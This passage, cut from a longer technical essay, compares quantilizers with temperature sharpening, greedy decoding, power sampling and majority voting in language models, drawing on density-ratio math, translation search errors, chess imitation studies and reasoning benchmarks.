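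How unlikely the first step is depends on whom the agent imitates. MIRI's defense assumes that delegating to a maximizer is bizarre, but it may not be for programmers, who run optimization routines all the time. Even at q = 1, an agent that imitates programmers would run them about as often as programmers do, and heavier selection could make this much more common if optimizers get good results.

### Tasks the imitator can't do the human way

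Taylor's Sudoku example shows that a strong guarantee can also make a system useless. If the AI's imitation of a human solver gets one puzzle in a million right, reliable success needs a q of about one in a million. The guarantee then allows up to a million times as much expected hidden harm as plain imitation.

She also considers penalties that constrain the AI less tightly than a quantilizer does, including one based on KL divergence. These might let the AI solve the puzzle, because it could choose some ways of filling in the grid much more often than the imitator would. But they give little assurance that it would solve the puzzle as a person would. This is hardly a problem for Sudoku, but it would be for an AI that runs a company, because people may object to its methods even when the results look good.

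Taylor suggests that the remedy may have to be something like "meeting halfway", the subject of Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. That article compares an approach suited to weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, with one suited to reasoners powerful enough to imitate people successfully. It looks for a way to combine them because practical systems will probably be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others. No single q suits such a system, because light selection would be enough for the tasks it imitates well, but on other tasks the system would fail unless the operator selected so heavily that the guarantee meant almost nothing.

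## The view that decoding selects the likely action, not the useful one

Carey's objection concerns how strongly a prompt selects. Another objection is that decoding selects for the wrong thing. A quantilizer ranks actions by utility, but lowering a model's temperature uses no utility function and only gives more weight to actions that were already likely. Karan and Du (2025) call this sharpening in *Reasoning with Sampling*. A language model doesn't rank its outputs by quality either. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the model's output as a set of probabilities with no "best" word in it, and treats choosing a word as a separate decision problem.

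This objection applies to sampling at any temperature below 1, and most strongly to greedy decoding. It doesn't apply to the q = 1 version of the view, because sampling at temperature 1 doesn't rank actions. The simplest case is a single choice among whole actions.

### The density ratios of temperature and greedy decoding

Let α = 1/T, and let m be the base probability of the mode. The temperature formula then becomes

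S(a) = P(a)^α / Z, where Z = Σ P(b)^α over all actions b.

Dividing by P(a) gives the factor by which the action's probability changes:

S(a)/P(a) = P(a)^(α−1) / Z.

When T is below 1, α is above 1 and this factor grows with P(a). The mode therefore gains the most, and the density ratio is

t = m^(α−1) / Z.

Since Z includes the term m^α, t can't exceed 1/m at any temperature from 0 to 1. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on the mode, so its density ratio there is exactly 1/m.

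Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5, α is 2, so the formula squares these numbers to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38. The table compares the result with greedy decoding and with a 0.2-quantilizer whose utility function ranks the rarest action highest. Because that action has probability 0.2, it fills the top fifth of the distribution, and the quantilizer always takes it.

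| Rule | Common action | Middle action | Rare action | Density ratio | Equivalent q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy people | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Low temperature looks mild in this example because half of all people do the same thing. If people instead gave hundreds of different answers, and the most common had a probability of 0.2%, greedy decoding would have a density ratio of 500.

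At temperatures above 1, by contrast, the factor P(a)^(α−1)/Z is largest for the rarest action. If people choose between a normal act and one that they take once in a million times, T = 2 makes the rare act about a thousand times as common. Taylor's bound is meant to prevent such increases, so the argument for moderation does not support high temperatures.

### Rare harms and common harms

If only one of the three actions is harmful, its column in the table gives the chance of harm under each rule. When the rare action is harmful, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance from 20% to 11% and greedy decoding cuts it to zero, but the quantilizer always takes that action. When the common action is harmful, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance from 50% to 66% and greedy decoding always takes that action, but the quantilizer never does.

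A short formula covers all such cases. Write w(a) for S(a)/P(a), and c(a) for the hidden cost of action a, as before. The average of w over human actions is 1, so

expected cost under S − expected cost under P = Cov(w, c),

where Cov is the covariance over human actions, which is positive when w and c tend to be high together. At temperatures below 1, w rises with an action's probability, so sharpening increases expected harm if the more common actions tend to be the more harmful ones, and reduces it if they tend to be less harmful. For a quantilizer, w is 1/q above the cut-off and zero below it. Its expected harm increases if the top-ranked actions are more harmful than average, however common they are.

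Sharpening makes an action more likely only if its base probability is above Z^(1/(α−1)), which is 0.38 in the example. If every harmful action is below that threshold, expected harm falls.

Low temperature suppresses people's rare lapses but makes their bad habits more frequent. Suppose 60% of drivers on some road exceed the speed limit, one in a thousand runs the red light at the end of it, and an imitator makes these two choices separately. At T = 0.5, the imitator speeds on 69% of trips and runs the light on about one in a million. With greedy decoding, it always speeds and never runs the light.

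Sharpening protects against the bizarre acts that worried MIRI better than a quantilizer does, because it makes rare acts even rarer. But it also makes rare successes rarer, which a quantilizer can make more common. So a sharpened imitator can be moderate without being a quantilizer in Taylor's sense, but it lacks the quantilizer's main advantage over imitation, searching for better actions.

### Likelihood as the reward

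Selecting by probability and selecting by utility are still closely related mathematically. Suppose an operator gives each action a reward r(a) and picks the distribution S that maximizes

E_S[r] − β·KL(S‖P),

where β sets the penalty for departing from the base distribution. Define

P\*(a) = P(a)·e^(r(a)/β) / N,

where N is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(a) and substituting it into the objective gives

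β ln N − β·KL(S‖P\*).

Only the second part depends on S, and it is best when the divergence is zero, so the solution is S = P\*. This is the exponential rule that, when the reward was profit, crashed the market in nearly every case.

Now let the reward be

r(a) = β(α − 1) ln P(a).

Then e^(r(a)/β) is P(a)^(α−1), and multiplying by P(a) gives P(a)^α, the distribution at temperature 1/α. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) uses this identity to train a model toward its own sharpened distribution. In the three-action example, with α = 2 and β = 1, the rewards are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Multiplying each base probability by e raised to its reward gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 again.

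Lowering the temperature is therefore a form of optimization, with likelihood as the utility. The same exponential rule can make risky actions more or less likely, depending on the utility it uses. In the trading example, the action that causes a crash is both the most profitable and the least likely, so using profit as the utility makes it almost certain, while using likelihood almost rules it out.

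Quantilizers come in when the penalty changes. The penalties that Taylor considered for the Sudoku problem belong to a family based on Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order λ:

D_λ(S‖P) = (1/(λ−1)) · ln Σ S(a)·(S(a)/P(a))^(λ−1).

As λ approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. As λ goes to infinity, the largest ratio dominates the sum and the divergence becomes ln t, where t is the density ratio. Taylor's agent maximizes its expected score minus γ times this divergence, where γ corresponds to β. Order 1 gives the exponential rule. At order infinity, the best choice is a quantilizer, because the penalty depends only on the density ratio and a quantilizer gains the most utility for any given density ratio. Its q depends on γ, the scores and the base distribution. Orders between 1 and infinity give compromises between the two rules.

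Suppose the common, middle and rare actions have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and γ is 1. The order-1 agent chooses them with probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which gives a density ratio of 2.6. The order-infinity agent is a 0.5-quantilizer. It never takes the common action, takes the middle one 60% of the time and the rare one 40% of the time, and has a density ratio of 2. If the rare action's score rose to 20, the order-1 agent would take it practically every time. The order-infinity agent would too, because the penalty for raising the probability from 0.2 to 1 is only 1.6 points. For an act that people take once in a million times, the penalty for certainty would be about 14 points for either agent, but the order-1 agent's penalty for a small increase is much lower. Taking the act 1% of the time would carry a penalty of about 0.08 points for the order-1 agent, compared with 9.2 for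 the order-infinity agent.

The score and the penalty can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| Score | KL penalty (order 1) | Density-ratio penalty (order infinity) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Exponential optimizer | Taylor's quantilizer |
| Log-likelihood | Temperature below 1 | Quantilizer that ranks by likelihood |

Some decoding methods fall in the last cell. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then draws from them in proportion. Except for how it treats the token at the cut-off, this is a p-quantilizer with likelihood as its utility function. Greedy decoding is also a quantilizer of this kind, with q = m. (For text, both rules act on one token at a time, and Karan and Du prove that lowering the temperature token by token doesn't sharpen the distribution of whole texts in the same way.)

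The objection is right about ordinary decoding but slightly too strong if it denies that selecting by likelihood can have the form of quantilization. Both of Taylor's results still hold for a quantilizer that ranks actions by likelihood, but the utility it gains is likelihood. Whether that gain is useful depends on how often the likelier action is also the better one.

### Why the most probable text can be unlike human text

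As α grows, the reward for likelihood outweighs the penalty, and all the probability moves to the mode, the most likely option. People often choose the mode when there are only three actions, but the most likely long sequence of choices may be one they almost never make.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, explain this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, but its probability is only about 0.08%. Any particular sequence with 14 heads and 6 tails is 161 times less likely, but there are 38,760 such sequences, and their combined probability is 19%. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of more than 53%.

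These ordinary results belong to what information theorists call the typical set, the sequences whose −ln p is close to the entropy of the distribution. The entropy of 20 flips is 12.2 nats. Each sequence with 14 heads has a −ln p of 12.2, while the all-heads sequence, which is the mode, has a −ln p of 7.1. As sequences get longer, the typical set holds more of the probability and the mode holds less. At 200 flips, the chance of getting only heads is about one in 10³¹.

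An imitator of these coin flips that always returned the mode would produce 20 heads every time. Each flip would look normal, since heads is the usual result, but a person gets the full sequence only about once in 1,250 attempts, so the density ratio is about 1,250. The coin example shows that random draws rarely hit the mode, but not that the mode is bad. Aboulalaâ argues against the mode separately, on the grounds that text which is as predictable as possible tells the reader almost nothing.

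A sampler at temperature 1 usually lands in the model's typical set, which may differ from that of human writing. Ahmed and Singh use an earlier theorem that limits how far a model's entropy can drift when its average error per token is small. For long texts the limit is too loose to help. With a total error of one nat spread over the whole text, the limit is higher than the largest entropy a text of that length could have. A low training error therefore can't rule out drift, although this doesn't prove that drift occurs.

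### Empty translations

Machine translation provided the first striking evidence about the modes of neural language models. A translation program usually relies on beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations and extends them one token at a time. Beam search can miss the mode, the most probable translation, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search to find it. Each additional token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far.

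They ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German. The most probable translation, or mode, was empty for 51.8% of all sentences and for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, compared with 30.3 for beam search and 29.3 for greedy decoding. The ordinary methods did well because they usually failed to find the mode. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6% of sentences and never returned an empty translation. A larger model still had empty modes for 25.8% of sentences.

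Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the practice of looking for the mode, rather than the models, which Stahlberg and Byrne had blamed. They studied translation between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and compared random samples from each model with human translations. The samples matched the human translations reasonably well in length, and in most cases in word patterns too, while beam search strayed further and usually produced translations that were too short. The models also spread probability widely. On text like the training data, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples accounted for between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode holds so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary". This supports plain sampling as a way to imitate people, though they don't claim that a single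 sample is the best translation to give a user.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution, but examines what causes bad modes and how to use mode-seeking methods despite them. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model can have a bad mode if its training data is contaminated. For example, suppose one translation in a thousand is blank by mistake, and the others are spread evenly over a million acceptable wordings. Sampling from a perfect imitator returns a blank 0.1% of the time, which matches the human error rate. But the blank is about a thousand times more probable than any single good translation, so choosing the mode always returns a blank.

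Holding the length constant removes much of the problem. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable text of a given length was more fluent and more relevant than the overall mode. Stahlberg and Byrne found something similar on about half of their test set, where exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, slightly above beam search at 37.0. Ruling out only the shortest translations worked less well, because many of the modes were then 30% to 50% as long as the source sentence. The failure seems to come largely from comparing texts of different lengths, so it doesn't show that likely texts are bad in general.

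### Recent models

Evidence on newer models is limited but consistent with this. Yoshida and colleagues found several kinds of degenerate mode in versions of LLaMA-7B, a general language model rather than a translation system. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues reported training models to match P^α over whole answers, raising α in stages to 4. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open base model, collapsed toward answers that were much too short, because shorter answers have higher probability. Methods that needed less compute and aimed at the same distribution avoided the collapse only because they never got close to that distribution.

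The instruction-tuned version of the same model did not collapse. Talwar and colleagues think chat tuning makes a model's predictions about length more definite. If so, the problem is worst for base models, which are the closest to pure imitators of human text. But Qwen2.5-7B is far from the frontier in 2026, so this result doesn't show whether the largest base models have the same problem.

Repetition is a related symptom. Once a likely phrase appears, it becomes more likely to be repeated, which Aboulalaâ gives as the reason greedy decoding falls into loops. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro getting stuck repeating itself in the programming tool Cursor, and describes such failures as uncommon. Such a loop doesn't show which complete text is most probable, so it is weaker evidence than an exact search.

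Likelihood still has some use as a guide to quality. Ahmed and Singh cite several studies in which the perceived quality of text rises with its likelihood up to a point and then falls. So mild sharpening may improve an imitator's output even where always choosing the most likely output would ruin it.

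## Whether the likelier action is also the better one: evidence from chess and reasoning

Sharpening improves an imitator's choices, without any utility function, if more likely actions tend to be better. This follows from the covariance formula for expected harm, with quality in place of harm. Chess is a good place to test whether more likely actions are better, because websites have recorded vast numbers of human moves and a strong engine can evaluate each one.

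### How averaging cancels independent errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ask whether a model that only imitates people can outperform all of them, which they call transcendence. In their theory, k experts face the same situations, and a random expert supplies each training example. A perfect imitator then learns the average of the experts' distributions. If Rᵢ is the expected reward of expert i, sampling from that average gives

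R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k)/k,

which can't exceed the largest Rᵢ. So an unsharpened imitator only performs as well as the average expert, which fits Jermyn's view that a single sample is hardly more capable than a person.

Sharpening can exceed this limit when experts make different mistakes. The paper illustrates this with two experts who each usually choose badly, but in opposite directions. The figures below are invented, and the middle action is best.

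| Source of the action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Second expert | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Imitator of both, temperature 1 | 27.5% | 45% | 27.5% |
| Imitator of both, temperature 0.5 | 21% | 57% | 21% |
| Imitator of both, greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Averaging halves the probability of each mistake but leaves the probability of the best action unchanged, so the best action becomes the mode. Greedy decoding then always chooses it, as would a 0.45-quantilizer with a perfect utility function. Whenever the mode is the best action, greedy decoding is equivalent to a quantilizer with q = m.

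If both experts had preferred the left action, averaging would not have cancelled anything out. The imitator would choose left 55% of the time at temperature 1, 60% of the time at temperature 0.5, and always with greedy decoding.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if greedy decoding beats the best expert, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature. They also prove that greedy decoding beats the best expert in two simple cases. In the first, a single expert knows the best action but sometimes acts at random. In the second, each expert knows the best action in some situations and acts at random elsewhere. For example, suppose ten experts each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions, and every position has 20 legal moves. Each expert finds the best move 14.5% of the time. In any position, a model that imitates all ten gives the best move a probability of 14.5% and each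 other move 4.5%, so greedy decoding always finds the best move.

### Chess models that outplay the people they imitate

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter transformers on games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They limited the games to players rated up to 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

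Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The researchers had rated these levels by playing them against programs that imitate human players. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy decoding, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. (The paper also gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000.) They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. A gain of 450 points is large, since under the standard Elo formula a player rated that far above an opponent should score about 93% against them. But the resulting rating is still ordinary for a human player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gave the mean Lichess rating as 1525, with 5% of players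 below 1000.

The third model did not exceed a rating of 1500, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its training data. They measured the entropy of people's choices, scaled by the number of legal moves, in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player.

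This explanation is plausible but rests on three datasets, and the entropy measure leaves out most of the middlegame because positions there rarely recur. The other two models also stopped near 1500, so the limit may instead be how well a small network can play without the board position as input.

The improvement came disproportionately from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model capped at 1000, playing at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move the model made, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and compared Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning. Low temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. They think weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and that lowering the temperature removes many of these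 blunders.

With almost no randomness, the model's moves also matched Stockfish's first choice more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%, though it still usually played a different move. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that errors were removed, not that the model can find solutions beyond human experts. They found a similar benefit from lower temperatures when language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages.

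### How often people play the likeliest move

Sharpening works in chess only if good moves are popular. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested how well 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, predicted human moves. The stronger versions generally predicted better for players of almost every rating. Since Stockfish looks only for good moves, this suggests that good moves are popular even among weak players.

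Playing well differs from playing like a person of a given strength. The same researchers built Maia, a set of nine neural networks for ratings from 1100 to 1900, to predict the moves people at each level would make. Each network predicted best for players rated near those whose games it was trained on. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one.

The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions where a model's top choice is the move the person made. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses it to compare another imitator, Allie, with whichever original Maia network is closest to the player's rating. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all of these models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

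| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Maia, closest rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, though a general language model, predicted human moves better than the first two generations of Maia, perhaps partly because its input included the game's earlier moves.

Later models predict human moves better by using more context. *Otter* (2026) uses time and earlier moves, and reports 55.23% accuracy against a published 53.25% for Maia-2. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a lead of 1.34 percentage points over Maia-3, which grows to 4.92 points when players are badly short of time. Some apparent randomness in human play is therefore predictable, but not all of it. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that even the same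 player won't always make the same move in the same position.

Prediction accuracy also varies with player strength. *Matilda* (2026) reports that the largest version of Maia-3 matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by those rated 2500 to 2800, but only 58.0% by those above 2800. The overall rise fits the idea that stronger players differ less in their choices, so sharpening has fewer independent errors to remove.

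Move-matching accuracy shows how far greedy decoding departs from human play. It equals the average probability that a person would make the model's top move, which is 57.1% for Maia-3. A move with that human probability has a density ratio of only 1.75 when the model always plays it. But the probability that a person would play 40 such moves in a row is about one in five billion, so the density ratio for the sequence is about five billion. (The exact figure would depend on the positions that arise.)

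An agent can choose a common human move at every turn and still play a game that almost no human would play. The model capped at 1000 shows how this affects strength. A weak player avoids blundering on most moves but rarely gets through a whole game without a blunder. A sharpened imitator can manage this much more often, which makes it unusually consistent for a player at that level.

The network plays near human strength because it learns to predict people's moves, not because of its architecture. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic architecture in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns to win by playing against itself, and added more than 100 Elo points to its strength. The resulting engine won tournaments against Stockfish.

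### Errors that people share

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a crowd's errors cancel. The researchers invented many facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on short texts written by these experts.

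When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer while the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common.

Abreu and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when nonexperts share misconceptions, as they often do. If the 80 mistaken experts were split evenly between two myths, each myth would have 40 supporters and the correct answer would have 20. Greedy decoding would then always give a false answer, while plain sampling would still be right a fifth of the time. A chess trap that most players fall for has the same effect, as speeding did among the drivers.

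A model can also outperform its sources because people write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two experts a and b, write r for an expert's expected reward on a question and g for the chance that this expert is the one who wrote about it. An imitator can beat both experts only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

so whoever is better on a question must also tend to write about it more often. The reason is that half of this quantity is the amount by which the imitator outperforms the average of the two experts.

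Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On an equal mix of questions from the two fields, each expert is right 70% of the time. An imitator of both is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time, even at temperature 1.

This doesn't contradict the proof in *Transcendence*, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply an example on any question. But it does mean that plain sampling can be more capable than any one person by covering more fields, even though it still does no better than the best expert on any single question. In the experiments, a model could become highly accurate even when each expert knew at most 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

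The third route in the taxonomy is skill generalization, where a model combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could. Like skill selection, it depends on what the model learns, so it doesn't require sharpening.

### Sharpening whole solutions

Karan and Du tested sharpening on tasks where an answer takes hundreds of tokens. Their method, power sampling, is meant to draw a complete solution with probability proportional to P^α, with α set to 4. It generates the solution in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favors text to which the model assigns higher probability. It does this ten times per block. With enough rewrites, the samples would follow the target distribution exactly. The method never checks whether the answer is correct.

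They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded correct solutions to problems from the MATH training set. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and the Diamond set of GPQA (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions). The scores are percentages of correct answers on one attempt.

| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
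|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
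| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat plain sampling in all nine comparisons. It beat GRPO on HumanEval with every model but trailed it on MATH500 with both Qwen models, which had been trained on similar problems. Lowering the temperature accounts for much of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained by power sampling.

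These are strong results for a method that uses no information about correctness. However, they come from small models, and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is instruction-tuned, so it doesn't purely imitate human text. Power sampling also generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

Results were less consistent on a separate test of general helpfulness, in which GPT-4-turbo judged each response against one of its own. Low temperature reduced Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.05% to 5.29%, while power sampling raised it to 8.59%. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling.

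Likelier solutions might be better partly because correct reasoning may leave a model with fewer doubtful choices. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of the model's predictions throughout its answers and found that wrong answers tended to have higher total entropy. This may partly be because wrong answers are longer, since total entropy also grows with length. High-entropy tokens were rare and clustered, much as the largest gains in chess came from a few positions, so Guo and colleagues concentrated rewriting near those tokens. Their method scored 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above the original method on all three, and ran up to 12.6 times faster than standard power sampling.

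### What explains the gains from power sampling

Karan and Du's explanation is that P^α is a good distribution to sample from. Talwar and colleagues dispute this because they found that the samplers don't reach P^α. When they ran Karan and Du's procedure for 400 steps, it behaved more like a simple search for higher probability as α rose, and it got stuck instead of exploring. A faster method, Power-SMC, develops many partial solutions in parallel and copies the promising ones. In an example with 64 partial solutions, almost all the weight was on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

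They then tried much simpler methods. Best-of-n by likelihood draws several solutions at temperature 0.25 and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. A variant compares 16 partial solutions every 64 tokens, then keeps and copies the four most probable. The table shows accuracy on MATH500. The last row is for the model that Talwar and colleagues trained to match P⁴ directly.

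| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-n by likelihood | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Trained to match P⁴ | Collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Best-of-n with copying came within about a point of Power-SMC for every model. Matching P⁴ more faithfully helped only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose GPQA score also rose from 35.1% at low temperature to 41.0%. It did little for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, and the base model's answers became much too short. Most other differences on GPQA were a few points and are hard to interpret with 198 questions.

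The accuracy comparison covers Power-SMC rather than Karan and Du's own sampler, so the criticism of their sampler relies on how the procedure behaved. Even if the criticism is right, it casts more doubt on the explanation for the benefit than on the benefit itself, because choosing solutions by their probability alone still made all three models more accurate on MATH500.

Talwar and colleagues describe earlier work that supports the same conclusion. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (2024), Huang and colleagues used a model's own log-probability as the reward, both to choose among responses and to train the model. According to Talwar and colleagues, this consistently improved on greedy decoding across a range of benchmarks.

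That method ideally targets the mode, but a modest number of samples rarely includes it. As with beam search in translation, the output therefore needn't be degenerate. Karan and Du also found that a moderate α of 4 worked best on MATH500, and they warn that maximizing likelihood outright isn't necessarily best for reasoning.

Results on newer models complicate both accounts. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that power sampling lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH500 score from 83.9% to 82.2% but raised its HumanEval score from 84.9% to 90.7%. With Qwen3.5-9B, power sampling did worse than standard decoding on most of the tests they ran.

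They blame the sampler, which gets trapped in plausible but wrong lines of reasoning. Their alternative runs several samplers with different values of α and swaps drafts between them, so that the less sharpened ones can explore. Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% on MATH500 with this method and 85.6% with a single sampler that generated as many tokens. So P^α may be a more useful target than Talwar and colleagues suggest, at least for models that already do well on the task.

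A sampler of this kind cannot favor a correct answer when the model gives a wrong one much more probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, and many other answers the rest of the time, each rarely. Sharpening this distribution with α = 4 cuts the chance of the right answer to about 1.2%. The chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts falls from 89% to about 12%.

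Karan and Du report no such loss overall, since power sampling solved about as many MATH500 problems as the base model when both had many attempts. But their sampler may avoid some of the loss if it falls short of P⁴. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match P^α more closely, larger values of α reduced the share of problems it solved in at least one of many attempts, though a mild α of 1.5 increased that share.

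## Majority voting over sampled answers

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, favors answers that many different solutions reach, whereas power sampling favors solutions that are likely as complete texts. A program asks a model the same question several times, at a temperature above zero so that the chains of reasoning differ. It then takes the final answer from each chain and returns the most frequent one. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

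### How a vote finds the mode

An answer's probability is the total probability of all the texts that end in it:

P(a) = Σ p(x), where the sum runs over all texts x whose final answer is a.

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability P(a), so the winner converges to the mode of the answer distribution. The mode may differ from the answer in the model's most probable text. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer, 12, by three different derivations that each have probability 0.15. It reaches a wrong answer, 15, by a single derivation with probability 0.30, and the remaining 0.25 is spread over many other answers. The most probable text ends in 15, but 12 wins the vote because its total probability is 0.45.

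The answer with the most votes wins, even without a majority. The table gives the approximate chance that voting returns the correct answer when that answer and one wrong answer share 75% of the probability and the rest is spread thinly over other answers.

| Number of votes | Correct answer 0.40, rival 0.35 | Correct answer 0.35, rival 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% |
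| No limit | 100% | 0% |

Swapping two similar probabilities reverses which answer is favored, and more votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. When the probabilities are close, voting also takes many samples to pick the favorite reliably. Here it takes about 800 votes for the favorite to have a 95% chance of winning.

With enough votes, majority voting amounts to greedy decoding over answers, so its density ratio approaches one over the winning answer's probability, or 2.5 in this example. With n votes, the ratio also can't exceed n, because the winner must be among the n samples. If the program displays one of the winning chains at random, the same ratio applies to complete texts, since every text that ends in the winning answer becomes more likely by the same factor. Voting therefore stays much closer to plain sampling than a method that always returns the most probable chain,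 which would have a very large density ratio for solutions hundreds of tokens long.

Temperature changes the distribution that the vote estimates. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raising the temperature on mathematics problems made single answers less accurate but made votes with enough samples more accurate, and the best temperature was often near 1. With few samples, a lower temperature did better because it takes fewer samples to identify the most common answer when the distribution is concentrated. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the distribution that the model learned, so with enough samples, voting seems to work best on something close to that distribution.

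### The modal ceiling

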